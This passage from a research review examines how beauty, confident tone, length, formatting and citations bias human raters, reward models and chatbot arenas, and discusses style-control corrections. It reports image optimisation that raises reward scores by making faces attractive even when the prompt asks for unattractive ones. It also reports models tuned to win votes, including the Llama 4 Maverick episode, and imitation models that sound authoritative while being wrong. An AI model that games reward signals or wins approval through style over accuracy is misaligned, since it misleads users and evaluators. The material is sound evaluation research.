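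Whether the students made a mistake is less clear. The questionnaire asked how they would feel about each characteristic if they took a course from this teacher, and an accent may grate more after a term with someone unpleasant. Appeal is also a matter of taste. The questionnaire didn't include a factual question, such as how many buttons were on his jacket, which would have been closer to counting tulips in an image. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a halo effect on loose questions, such as "How well does this match?", than on questions with a definite answer.

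Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974) that comes closer to judging an image against a prompt, because the raters read the work they were judging. Male students graded an essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed the writer was unattractive. The difference was especially large when the essay was poor. If images work the same way, beauty should raise accuracy ratings most when part of the prompt is missing from the image.

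A related idea is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. Psychologists have proposed that people notice this ease but mistake its cause, so a statement in clear print seems truer and a simple shape seems more pleasing. Fluency and the halo effect can favor different images. Mist makes the bicycle picture more beautiful but harder to read, so a halo effect would raise its score for prompt match, while fluency might raise the score of the plain snapshot. The image studies described below don't separate the two effects.

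### Attractive faces and image quality

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Harvey Mannering, Zhiwu Huang and Adam Prügel-Bennett of the University of Southampton tested for a halo effect in image rankings. They asked 47 people recruited online to rank 20 sets of four faces, some by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". All the participants believed every face was AI-generated, but half the faces were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

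The main analysis uses only the two photographs in each set. Both show real people, so neither has the malformed eyes or waxy skin of a bad generation, and a rater who cared only about those faults would have no reason to prefer the more attractive person. For each participant, Mannering and colleagues calculated the average difference between that participant's attractiveness ratings of the higher-ranked and lower-ranked photographs. The difference was reliably above zero under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetics), but smaller under the fidelity instruction (p = 0.028). More trustworthy faces also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no clear difference.

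The instruction reduced the influence of attractiveness but didn't remove it. The p-values indicate that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how large the influence is, and with 47 people any estimate of its size would be rough.

The order of the questions is a more serious problem. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so someone who had just put a face first may have rated it as more attractive for that reason. Nisbett and Wilson found this kind of influence, in which an overall judgment affects how people rate a particular quality. Asking a separate group to rate attractiveness would have ruled it out.

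The study's photographs may also have differed in quality. None carried the dataset's "blurry" label, but portraits can still vary in lighting, pose and focus. If the more attractive people tended to have better portraits, participants were partly correct to rank those portraits higher for quality. Even without such differences, "quality" is vague enough that a participant could reasonably count an attractive subject as part of it.

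Above all, the participants had no prompt, so they judged the technical quality of face images, not whether the images matched a request. The study shows that attractiveness can affect judgments of technical quality, which makes a similar effect on judgments of prompt match more plausible but doesn't demonstrate one.

### What the rankings would do to a leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues then used the rankings to simulate an arena with two teams. From each set of four faces, they chose a less attractive photograph for one team and a more attractive generated face for the other. Each team started at 1500 Elo points, and the participants' rankings decided the matches. The researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times with the matches in random order, then repeated it with more attractive photographs against less attractive generated faces.

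| Matchup | Mean attractiveness, photographs | Mean attractiveness, generated faces | Generated team's lead, all participants | Lead, fidelity instruction | Lead, aesthetic instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated faces more attractive | 34.1 | 67.9 | +124 | +117 | +131 |
| Photographs more attractive | 63.5 | 53.7 | −12 | +3 | −24 |

A lead of 124 points means winning about 67% of the time. The second row makes it less likely that people simply prefer generated faces, as the first row alone might suggest. But the two matchups are uneven, because the generated faces were 34 points more attractive in the first, while the photographs were only 10 points more attractive in the second. Under the fidelity instruction, the photographs didn't win even with that advantage.

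We can roughly allow for the unequal gaps in attractiveness by drawing a straight line through the two results for all participants. On that line, the generated faces would lead by about 19 points at equal attractiveness, so attractiveness would account for about 105 of the 124 points. This is only a guide, because a straight line fits any two results. But when the researchers repeated the simulation for other gaps in attractiveness, the more attractive team again tended to do better.

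The ratings have a standard error of only 0.6 points, but this measures how much they change when the same votes arrive in a different order, not how much they would change with a different 47 people. Mannering and colleagues describe the matchups as constructed scenarios that show a vulnerability, and don't estimate how inaccurate any existing leaderboard is. An arena that covers landscapes, logos and diagrams as well as portraits would presumably be less vulnerable.

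The comparison between photographs and generated faces also assumes that the photographs are better images. Research on whether people can tell them apart gives this some support. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, participants judged real faces to be real more often than they did synthetic faces made by diffusion models, the type that Mannering and colleagues used. An earlier experiment with an older type of generator found the opposite. An automatic detector also rated the generated faces as more likely to be fake in 87 of the 100 sets in the Southampton study, but its ratings aren't human judgments of quality. The main result doesn't depend on those ratings, because it compares photographs only with each other.

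### Attractiveness in reward models

If attractiveness sways the people who vote, it should also sway the reward models trained on their votes. Mannering and colleagues used an image editor to change 100 CelebA-HQ portraits one attribute at a time, such as hair colour, age or attractiveness, by varying amounts. They made four edits for each of 40 attributes, giving 16,000 images. Each model scored the images against the same caption, "a photo of a face".

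| Preference reward model | Correlation of score with attractiveness edit | Rank among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

The controls were CLIP and the LAION aesthetics predictor, which were not trained on this kind of vote. Attractiveness was not among the top five attributes for either. Several of the preference models started as copies of CLIP, so the votes are a likely source of the difference. More detailed captions, which a language model wrote for each image, generally reduced the correlations but eliminated only ImageReward's.

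ImageReward's annotation guidelines put less weight on personal taste than the others did, which might explain its lower correlation. Mannering and colleagues also note that its annotators had to describe and score the images before ranking them, which may have slowed them down. In their own study, people who took longer showed less bias, but not reliably. ImageReward also builds on a different vision-language model, BLIP, so its training votes may not fully explain the lower correlation.

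An edit that makes a face more attractive may also smooth the skin, change the light or remove flaws from the picture. To test attractiveness without these editing effects, Mannering and colleagues used HPSv3 to score unedited photographs from two collections with attractiveness labels. The scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in both collections, and attractiveness was the best single predictor of the score among the 40 attributes. That correlation corresponds to about 12% of the variation in scores, so most of the variation depends on something else, even for faces.

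### When the prompt asks for an unattractive face

In one part of the paper, Mannering and colleagues gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and then used a method called ReNO to improve the results. A generator turns random noise into an image. ReNO adjusts that noise step by step to raise the finished image's score from a reward model, in this case HPSv2.1. The reward model takes the prompt as input along with the image, so in principle its score should fall if the image stops matching the prompt.

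Optimisation made the faces more attractive and raised their scores. A separate model, trained on human labels, rated attractiveness from 0 to 1. For the generator PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 after 20 steps, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. For SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. PixArt-α had followed the instruction before optimisation but no longer did afterwards.

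In a smaller test with PixArt-α, faces also became more attractive when the prompt asked for an attractive face or just a face, not only when it asked for an unattractive one. Among the 300 images in that test, an automatic classifier found that 61 faces changed from male to female and three changed from female to male. Most of the faces that changed age group became younger. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 pushed faces in the same direction, as did fine-tuning a smaller face generator with PickScore.

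Here a reward model trained on human votes clearly favoured looks over the instruction. But the prompt is an extreme case because it asks for the opposite of what the reward model scores highly. A bicycle picture doesn't need five tulips instead of three to be attractive, so the same optimisation might not change the number of tulips. The experiment also doesn't show what human raters would have said. People comparing the two PixArt-α faces with the prompt beside them might have noticed at once that the optimised one was wrong.

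### Correcting the score for attractiveness

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from the scores. Their aim was for a score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. They start with the reward model's score *S* and the predicted attractiveness *A*, and calculate a corrected score

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

When attractive faces get scores that are too high, β₀ comes out negative and works as a penalty on attractiveness. The constant β₁ shifts all the scores equally. To choose the two numbers, the researchers minimise

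$$\lVert S - \hat{S} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat{S})$$

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when knowing one gives no information about the other. The weight λ sets the trade-off between keeping the scores close to the originals and making them independent of attractiveness.

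Five generators each produced 10,000 images, of which 1,000 were used to set the correction and the other 9,000 to test it. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored by HPSv3, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. It also fell for every other combination of the four reward models and five generators, and none of the corrected correlations exceeded 0.11.

Before any correction, the correlations in this test ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, well below those for the edited portraits. For FLUX.2, the correlation was at most 0.19. The prompts were more detailed, and many things besides attractiveness varied from image to image. So attractiveness may dominate a score when little else changes but matter much less in ordinary use.

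The correction works only for qualities that researchers have identified and can measure. They can measure facial attractiveness, although the model they use reflects the tastes of the people who labelled its training photographs. Mist, low sun and fine fur would each need a separate measure. Removing a bonus for beauty also adds no information about the prompt, so a reward model that didn't detect the missing sign before the correction still wouldn't detect it afterwards.

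### Do looks affect judgments of fact?

Whether a face is real or generated is a question of fact, like whether a picture contains a sign. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025) had 150 people rate 109 photographs of faces for attractiveness and other qualities. They then told participants that some of the faces were AI-generated, though all were real, and asked which ones. Because participants rated attractiveness first, their judgments of which faces were real could not have influenced those ratings. According to PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds*, men were more likely to judge attractive faces real, while women were more likely to judge both very attractive and very unattractive faces real.

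Other evidence points the opposite way. PsyPost's *People worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* (2023) describes an experiment in which 610 people rated real and generated faces on 14 attributes. Attractive, symmetrical and smooth-skinned faces were less likely to pass as human. Unlike the previous study, this one included generated faces, so a polished look may have been a useful clue.

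People may treat an image's beauty as evidence, but what they infer from it depends on what they associate with beauty. A rater who associates polish with capable models may assume that a polished image followed the prompt. One who has seen many glossy images with six-fingered hands may examine it more closely. Beauty is likely to inflate ratings of prompt match, but this effect could weaken or reverse as raters get used to generated images.

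### Why joint ratings of looks and match don't settle it

Several large datasets contain separate human ratings of how good an image looks and how well it matches its prompt. Annotators for *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) answered both "How well does the image match the description?" and "How aesthetically pleasing is the image?" In *AGIQA-3K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 21 graduate students rated 2,982 images on two sliders, one for perceptual quality, including aesthetics and technical faults, and one for alignment with the prompt. *Q-Eval-100K* (Zhang, Kou and colleagues, 2025) collected the same two kinds of score from more than 200 people for 60,000 images and 40,000 videos.

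It is tempting to correlate the two scores and call the result a halo. The trouble is that some models are better than others at both. Suppose that a weak model's images average 2 out of 5 for looks and 2 for match, and a strong model's images average 4 for both. Within each model, suppose that looks and match are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The differences between the models contribute a variance of 1 to each score and a covariance of 1, and the differences within them contribute a variance of 0.25 and no covariance. With equal numbers of images from each model, the overall correlation is

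$$r = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25} = 0.8$$

This is higher than any of Thorndike's figures, and the example contains no halo at all.

*AGIQA-3K* mixes models in this way. Its six generators range from AttnGAN, an early system whose images are barely recognisable, to Midjourney. CLIP's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human alignment ratings over all the images, but only 0.24 over images from the two best generators and 0.23 over those from the middle two. Much of the overall correlation therefore came from differences between good and bad generators. The correlation between how good an image looks and how well it matches its prompt could also shrink when the generators compared are of similar quality.

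Some patterns in the data suggest that the students could judge alignment separately from perceptual quality. As prompts gained more details and styles, Midjourney's perceptual quality score stayed high while its alignment score fell. Stable Diffusion XL showed roughly the reverse, with fairly steady alignment and declining perceptual quality. If there was a halo effect, it wasn't strong enough to hide Midjourney's omissions. It may still have made the drop in alignment smaller, since nobody knows how low the score would have been for plainer images with the same omissions.

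Real trade-offs between image quality and alignment can also hide a halo effect. Stable Diffusion has a setting that controls how strongly the prompt guides the image. When Li and colleagues doubled it, perceptual quality fell sharply, and when they halved it, alignment suffered more. In a dataset full of such trade-offs, the correlation between quality and alignment ratings could be near zero even if beauty raised every alignment rating a little. The weak correlations in the ratings from ByteDance's trained experts probably mean that their halo effect was small, but trade-offs could have hidden a larger one.

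More careful quality control doesn't necessarily help either. Zhang and colleagues accepted a batch of ratings only if its ranking of certain test items correlated above 0.8 with scores that experts had agreed on. This keeps out careless annotators, but if the experts gave beautiful images too much credit for alignment, an annotator who did the same would pass.

A fairer analysis would compare images that the same model made from the same prompt. Even then, a failed generation can be both ugly and wrong. If the prompt asks for a cat and the cat has merged with a fence, a rater is right to mark the image down for both appearance and accuracy.

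### An experiment that would separate beauty from faithfulness

None of the studies described here changes an image's beauty, keeps its faithfulness fixed and then asks only about the prompt. The experiment would not be hard to run. It needs four versions of each picture, in a two-by-two design:

| | Meets every requirement | Fails one requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Flat light, three tulips | Flat light, five tulips |
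| Striking | Low sun and mist, three tulips | Low sun and mist, five tulips |

An image editor could make the striking versions from the plain ones. Each rater would see only one version of a picture, as in the study by Gulati and colleagues, and answer one question about whether it shows everything in the prompt. The study would not ask about beauty, because that might prompt raters to think about it.

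The study would need two checks. One group would rate only beauty, to confirm that the striking versions are more striking. Another group would count the tulips and look for the sign without knowing the purpose of the study, to confirm that nothing else had changed. The silent video served the same purpose in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. If mist covered part of the basket, for example, raters could miscount the tulips without any halo effect.

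The wording of the question matters too. In a pilot with 200 images, Otani and colleagues asked raters how well images matched their prompts, using two sets of answer labels. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.07 with the vaguer labels and 0.26 with the more precise ones. Ratings this noisy could hide a real effect of beauty. The *ImageReward* scale is more explicit and gives its top mark only to images that include all the objects in the text with the right properties. A yes/no question about whether the image meets every requirement would be clearer still, and would allow analysis with signal detection theory.

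Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Call it a hit when a rater says that a complete image follows the prompt, and a false alarm when the rater says the same of a faulty one. If *H* and *F* are the rates of hits and false alarms, and *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

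A higher *d′* means that the rater is better at telling complete images from faulty ones. A negative *c* means that the rater says yes too readily. The following rates are invented.

| Images and effect of beauty | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* | Average share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| Striking, raters more lenient | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 62% |
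| Striking, raters discriminate less well | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| Striking, both effects | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% |

In the second and third rows, raters pass faulty images nearly twice as often when the images are striking as when they are plain. The false-alarm rates are identical in both rows, so only the hit rates, which measure how often raters accept complete images, can distinguish the two cases. Lenient raters also accept more of the complete images, as we would expect from a halo effect, while raters who discriminate less well reject more of them, as we would expect if the lighting distracted them from the details.

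The last column assumes equal numbers of complete and faulty images and shows what researchers would miss if they compared only average ratings. Leniency raises the average, but poorer discrimination leaves it at 50%, so beauty would seem harmless even though it had halved *d′*.

Leniency alone also raises false alarms by 15 points and hits by only 9, because most complete images were already passing. A larger effect on faulty images would therefore need no special explanation. If Landy and Sigall's good essays were rated near the top of the scale, the same ceiling effect could partly explain why a writer's looks mattered more when the essay was poor.

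A negative *c* would not quite prove that a striking image seems more accurate, because it could also come from raters who are unsure and give the image the benefit of the doubt. Asking raters who say yes to point to the sign, or paying them for correct answers, would help show whether they believe the image matches the prompt.

The study wouldn't need to be large. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 120 independent judgments of faulty images in each style to detect a rise in false alarms from 16% to 31%. They would need about 190 judgments of complete images in each style to detect the smaller rise in hits, from 84% to 93%. Collecting 200 judgments for each combination of style and completeness would take 800 in total and cost $32 at the four cents a task that Otani and colleagues paid in their pilot. A real study should pay more and use many different prompts,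 since results from the bicycle prompt alone might depend on how easy the tulips are to count.

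## Are judgments of text, video and web pages distorted in the same way?

In an experiment on text similar to the one just described, researchers made a chatbot's answers sound more or less confident and counted how many errors raters missed. Studies of text also have an advantage over studies of images because a program can count some of the features that impress readers, such as words, headings and bold phrases. One chatbot arena has used such counts to correct its rankings since 2024.

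### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had chatbots summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do everyday tasks. Hidden instructions told some to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and others to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found an error.

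| Tone of answer | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

An inconsistency is a failure of faithfulness, in which the answer changes or misrepresents information from the request.

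The crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, which had the most. They reported about 57 errors for every 100 implied by the researchers' rates in the cautious answers, but only nine per 100 in the assertive ones. The researchers' rates are rough because they come from about 60 answers per tone, and the researchers knew what they were testing. But the crowdworkers' rates, which come from about 300 answers per tone, fell as the tone became more confident.

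The guidelines told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A confident answer may have persuaded them that it was right, or it may have given them no reason to look anything up. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong, which means the experiment changed more than the tone.

Complex language did not have this effect. When Hosking and colleagues asked models for simple or complex language, the crowdworkers reported factual errors at similar rates in both (5.1% and 4.4%).

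The study's attention checks give clearer evidence of a halo effect. In these checks, one of the two answers was written for a different prompt. This made it irrelevant but no less true, and annotators were instructed to judge truth regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors in the misplaced answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators first form an overall opinion of an answer, which then influences how they judge each kind of error.

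Overall scores tracked an answer's errors more closely when annotators first went through a list of error types than when other people gave only a score. This supports the idea that some people would change their vote on the two bicycles if the page listed the prompt's requirements.

### Style without accuracy

In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained their own imitations to test this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the answers from the best imitation as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

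Tests of knowledge gave a different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, the larger of two LLaMA models scored 20% before the imitation training and 15% after, while ChatGPT scored 31%. But the model had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before the training. GPT-4 rated 98% of its answers as authoritative in tone, up from 57%. In one example, an imitation model answered a technical question with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

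Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can miss errors in answers that sound confident. Their data support this only indirectly, because the crowdworkers didn't rate answers to the Natural Questions test. The votes also reflected a real improvement, since the original models often ignored the instruction and the imitation models stayed on task. The crowdworkers may therefore have judged instruction following correctly and misjudged only how much the imitation models knew.

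### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced the effect of length from preference data to reward models and then to trained chatbots. They used three collections of paired answers. In WebGPT, people chose the better answer to a general question. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a program generated one answer to be better than the other, and no one voted. Lengths are in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

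| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before training | 100 tokens | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training | 230 tokens | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

People who compared WebGPT answers chose the longer one only slightly more than half the time, yet the scores from a reward model trained on their choices correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that the models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. A weak preference for longer answers in the votes could become a strong one in the reward model because length was an easy pattern to learn.

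To calculate the last row, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, almost all of the apparent improvement disappeared. They also trained chatbots with a reward based only on length, and these beat the original models about as often as chatbots trained with the usual reward did (56% and 58% of comparisons on WebGPT, respectively). Language models judged these comparisons in place of people, and they may also be biased towards longer answers.

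But training the WebGPT chatbot on length must have changed something else about its answers that helped them win. They averaged 118 tokens, only 18 more than before. When the researchers instead took the longest of eight answers from the original model, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons.

Recent human votes show a stronger preference for length. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors, who mostly asked their own questions, compared the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes in which the lengths differed. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason.

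Some of the short answers were probably inadequate, though. About a fifth of the lowest-rated chatbot's answers were under 150 characters, and someone who wanted an explanation could reasonably prefer almost any longer answer. The better chatbots may also have written more, in which case some of the apparent preference for length would be a preference for their other strengths.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. It estimates the effects of length, formatting and language together, allowing for differences between models. One-standard-deviation increases in length, bold text and variety of vocabulary were associated with 8%, 11% and 17% higher odds of winning, respectively. These effects are small. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning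 from 50% to about 53%.

The features are also hard to separate because long answers tend to contain more bold text and lists. Bold text was associated with 27% higher odds when considered alone, 19% after controlling for other formatting, and 11% after also controlling for length and language.

Bold text mattered less when voters had continued the conversation before voting. It was associated with 16% higher odds of winning the vote after a single question but only 3% higher odds after several, while the effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed. Voters who spent longer with the chatbots may have relied less on first impressions. But voters chose whether to continue, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

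Automated judges can exaggerate these preferences. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers and preferred the formatted one 57% of the time, while four of five language models chose it almost every time. With so small a sample, the human figure could easily be 13 points higher or lower, but the gap would still be large. The evidence on length is less one-sided. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice on 419 pairs, and in 248 of those it chose a long answer over the concise one people preferred.

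### Citations that nobody checks

Readers can check whether a citation supports the claim next to it, but voters in *Search Arena* (2025), which compares chatbots that search the web, seem not to have done so. Answers with more citations tended to win, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29.

Voters in *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, were more discerning. They rewarded supporting citations and penalised irrelevant ones, perhaps because they knew the papers better. But voters don't always check carefully just because the subject is academic. According to *OmniScientist* (2025), the number of citations had an almost decisive effect on votes about literature reviews.

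People seem to notice some visible problems. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people were less likely to choose an answer whose citations didn't match its reference list, and that they preferred more varied citations but fewer in total.

### Style control

In August 2024, the LMSYS group, which ran Chatbot Arena (later LMArena and now Arena), introduced a correction for length and formatting. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the method adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry model as extra variables:

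$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[(s_A - s_B) + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right]\right)}$$

As before, *s* is a model's score. Each *z* measures how the two answers differ in one feature, and its coefficient γ measures how much that difference affects the vote. The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. If *f* is the count of a feature in an answer, the difference is

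$$z = \text{normalised value of } \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the length difference relative, so 20 extra tokens matter much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

Suppose model A writes 900 tokens, model B writes 300, and A wins 65% of the votes between them. Without style control, the gap between their scores is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, which is 108 Elo points. The relative difference in length is 600/1200, or 0.5. If the average across all votes is zero and the standard deviation is 0.25, the standardized difference, *z*, is 2. LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, so length accounts for 2 × 0.249, or about 0.50, of the gap. That leaves 0.12, or 21 Elo points. If the answers were equally long, A would be expected to win only 53% of the votes.

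If model A always wrote three times as much as model B, votes comparing the two couldn't show whether A won because of its length or something else. The regression separates these explanations by using votes on many models, whose answers vary in length from one question to the next.

In the LMSYS estimates, length mattered far more than formatting, whose coefficients were all between 0.019 and 0.031. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, however, lists had a larger coefficient (0.29) than length (0.17), while in the second round length had the larger one (0.39 against 0.22). The coefficients therefore depend on the models and voters, so researchers can't simply apply one arena's coefficients to another.

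The next table shows some of the ranks that changed when LMSYS introduced the correction. The hard prompts are a more demanding subset.

| Model | All prompts, before | All prompts, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
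| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The two small models at the bottom of the table lost the most. ChatGPT-4o was first in both rankings. According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

The correction can change rankings more when it covers more features. Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for language as well as length and formatting, and 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose by 43 places, while gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell by 48.

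### When the longer answer is better

A longer answer may win because it is more complete, in which case style control removes real quality from the score. LMSYS acknowledged this when it introduced the method, giving the example of a question that requires reasoning, where showing the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

To see why the votes don't reveal how much quality is lost, let *γ₀* be voters' liking for length itself, and *w_q* the weight they put on completeness. Suppose that an increase of one unit in *z* brings, on average, an increase of *κ* in completeness. The regression doesn't include completeness, so it estimates

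$$\gamma = \gamma_0 + \kappa\, w_q$$

A coefficient of 0.249 could come from voters who like padding and don't care about completeness, or from voters who care only about completeness. In the worked example, the correction subtracts about 87 Elo points from model A whether voters gave it those points for padding or for better answers. The beauty coefficient for images is ambiguous in the same way.

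The Compar:IA votes suggest that at least part of the length effect reflects completeness. One standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% higher odds among longer ones, as we would expect if short answers often leave out something useful and long ones usually don't. Voters may also have trouble noticing differences in length between two long answers.

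The second round of *RSI Arena* points the same way. Each agent received the votes on its chatbot and had three more days to improve it. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from a median of 61 tokens per answer to 508, and its rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 points below. Both ratings include style control, so voters seem to have valued something besides the extra length, although the correction may have been too small for such short answers. A chatbot could also do well with shorter answers than before. The one trained by GPT-6 Astra went from a median of 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with the reference model.

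If length and formatting were pure bias, style control should bring an arena's ranking closer to independent measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the 38 models in both lists, the rank correlation was 0.72 without a correction, 0.70 with a correction for formatting, and 0.64 with the full correction. The formatting correction also lowered the correlation with six other benchmarks, but all the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

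These results don't show that voters were right to reward formatting. The companies with the most capable models may also put the most effort into style. Formatting would then predict capability without making any answer better, and removing its effect would lower the rankings' correlation with benchmarks even if voters' preference for formatting were pure bias. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. An experiment that showed voters the same answer with and without formatting could provide stronger evidence.

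### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as a downloadable model. Its announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the model second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But as Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed out, the version in the arena wasn't the one Meta had released.

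In a statement also quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the released version to the arena and changed its policies.

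According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the released version of Llama 4 lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the experimental version used in the arena. Meta said it had optimised that version for "conversationality", AI News reported. In the arena, the released version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

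Style control would have given only a partial warning, because it corrected for length and formatting but not for emoji or a friendly tone. With it switched on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The two versions may also have differed in more than style, so the gap in their ranks doesn't measure how much voters rewarded style alone.

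In 2025, Arena researchers Chen, Chiang and colleagues addressed part of this gap in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by adding emoji counts and the emotional tone of answers to the regression. They faced the same difficulty as before, because a positive tone may accompany better answers. Like the correction for attractive faces, their correction works only for known features, and a developer who tunes a model for votes can find others.

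In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### Video and web pages

In a video, the equivalent of a missing sign might be a ball that passes through a table for half a second. Physics-IQ and VideoPhy-2, two benchmarks for video generators, assess physical correctness separately, so a clip can't earn full marks just by looking real. Their scores can show that a generator with realistic images gets the physics wrong, but not that realism makes people overlook the error. The video ratings in *Q-Eval-100K* have the same limitation as its image ratings.

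A direct test would show people the same clip with plain and cinematic colours, then ask what happened in it. Errors may be easier to miss in video than in still images. People can take their time counting the tulips in a picture, but to check the order of events in a video, they have to remember them or replay the clip.

Good design can hide a broken function on a generated web page. If the prompt asks for a booking form, a form whose button does nothing looks the same as a working one until someone clicks it. Voters who try to make a booking would notice the fault, but those who judge the page by its first screen would reward polish over function. An arena could estimate the size of this effect by recording whether voters used each requested function before voting. A program could also test the functions and produce a checklist score that doesn't depend on looks.

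*Copilot Arena* (2025), which compares models that complete code for programmers as they work, offers weak evidence that style matters less when people have a practical use for the output. When the researchers controlled for the length of the code and the time it took to appear, the broad tiers of the ranking hardly changed. But code completions don't have the visual appeal of a web page, so the result may not apply to web design.

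### What carries over to images

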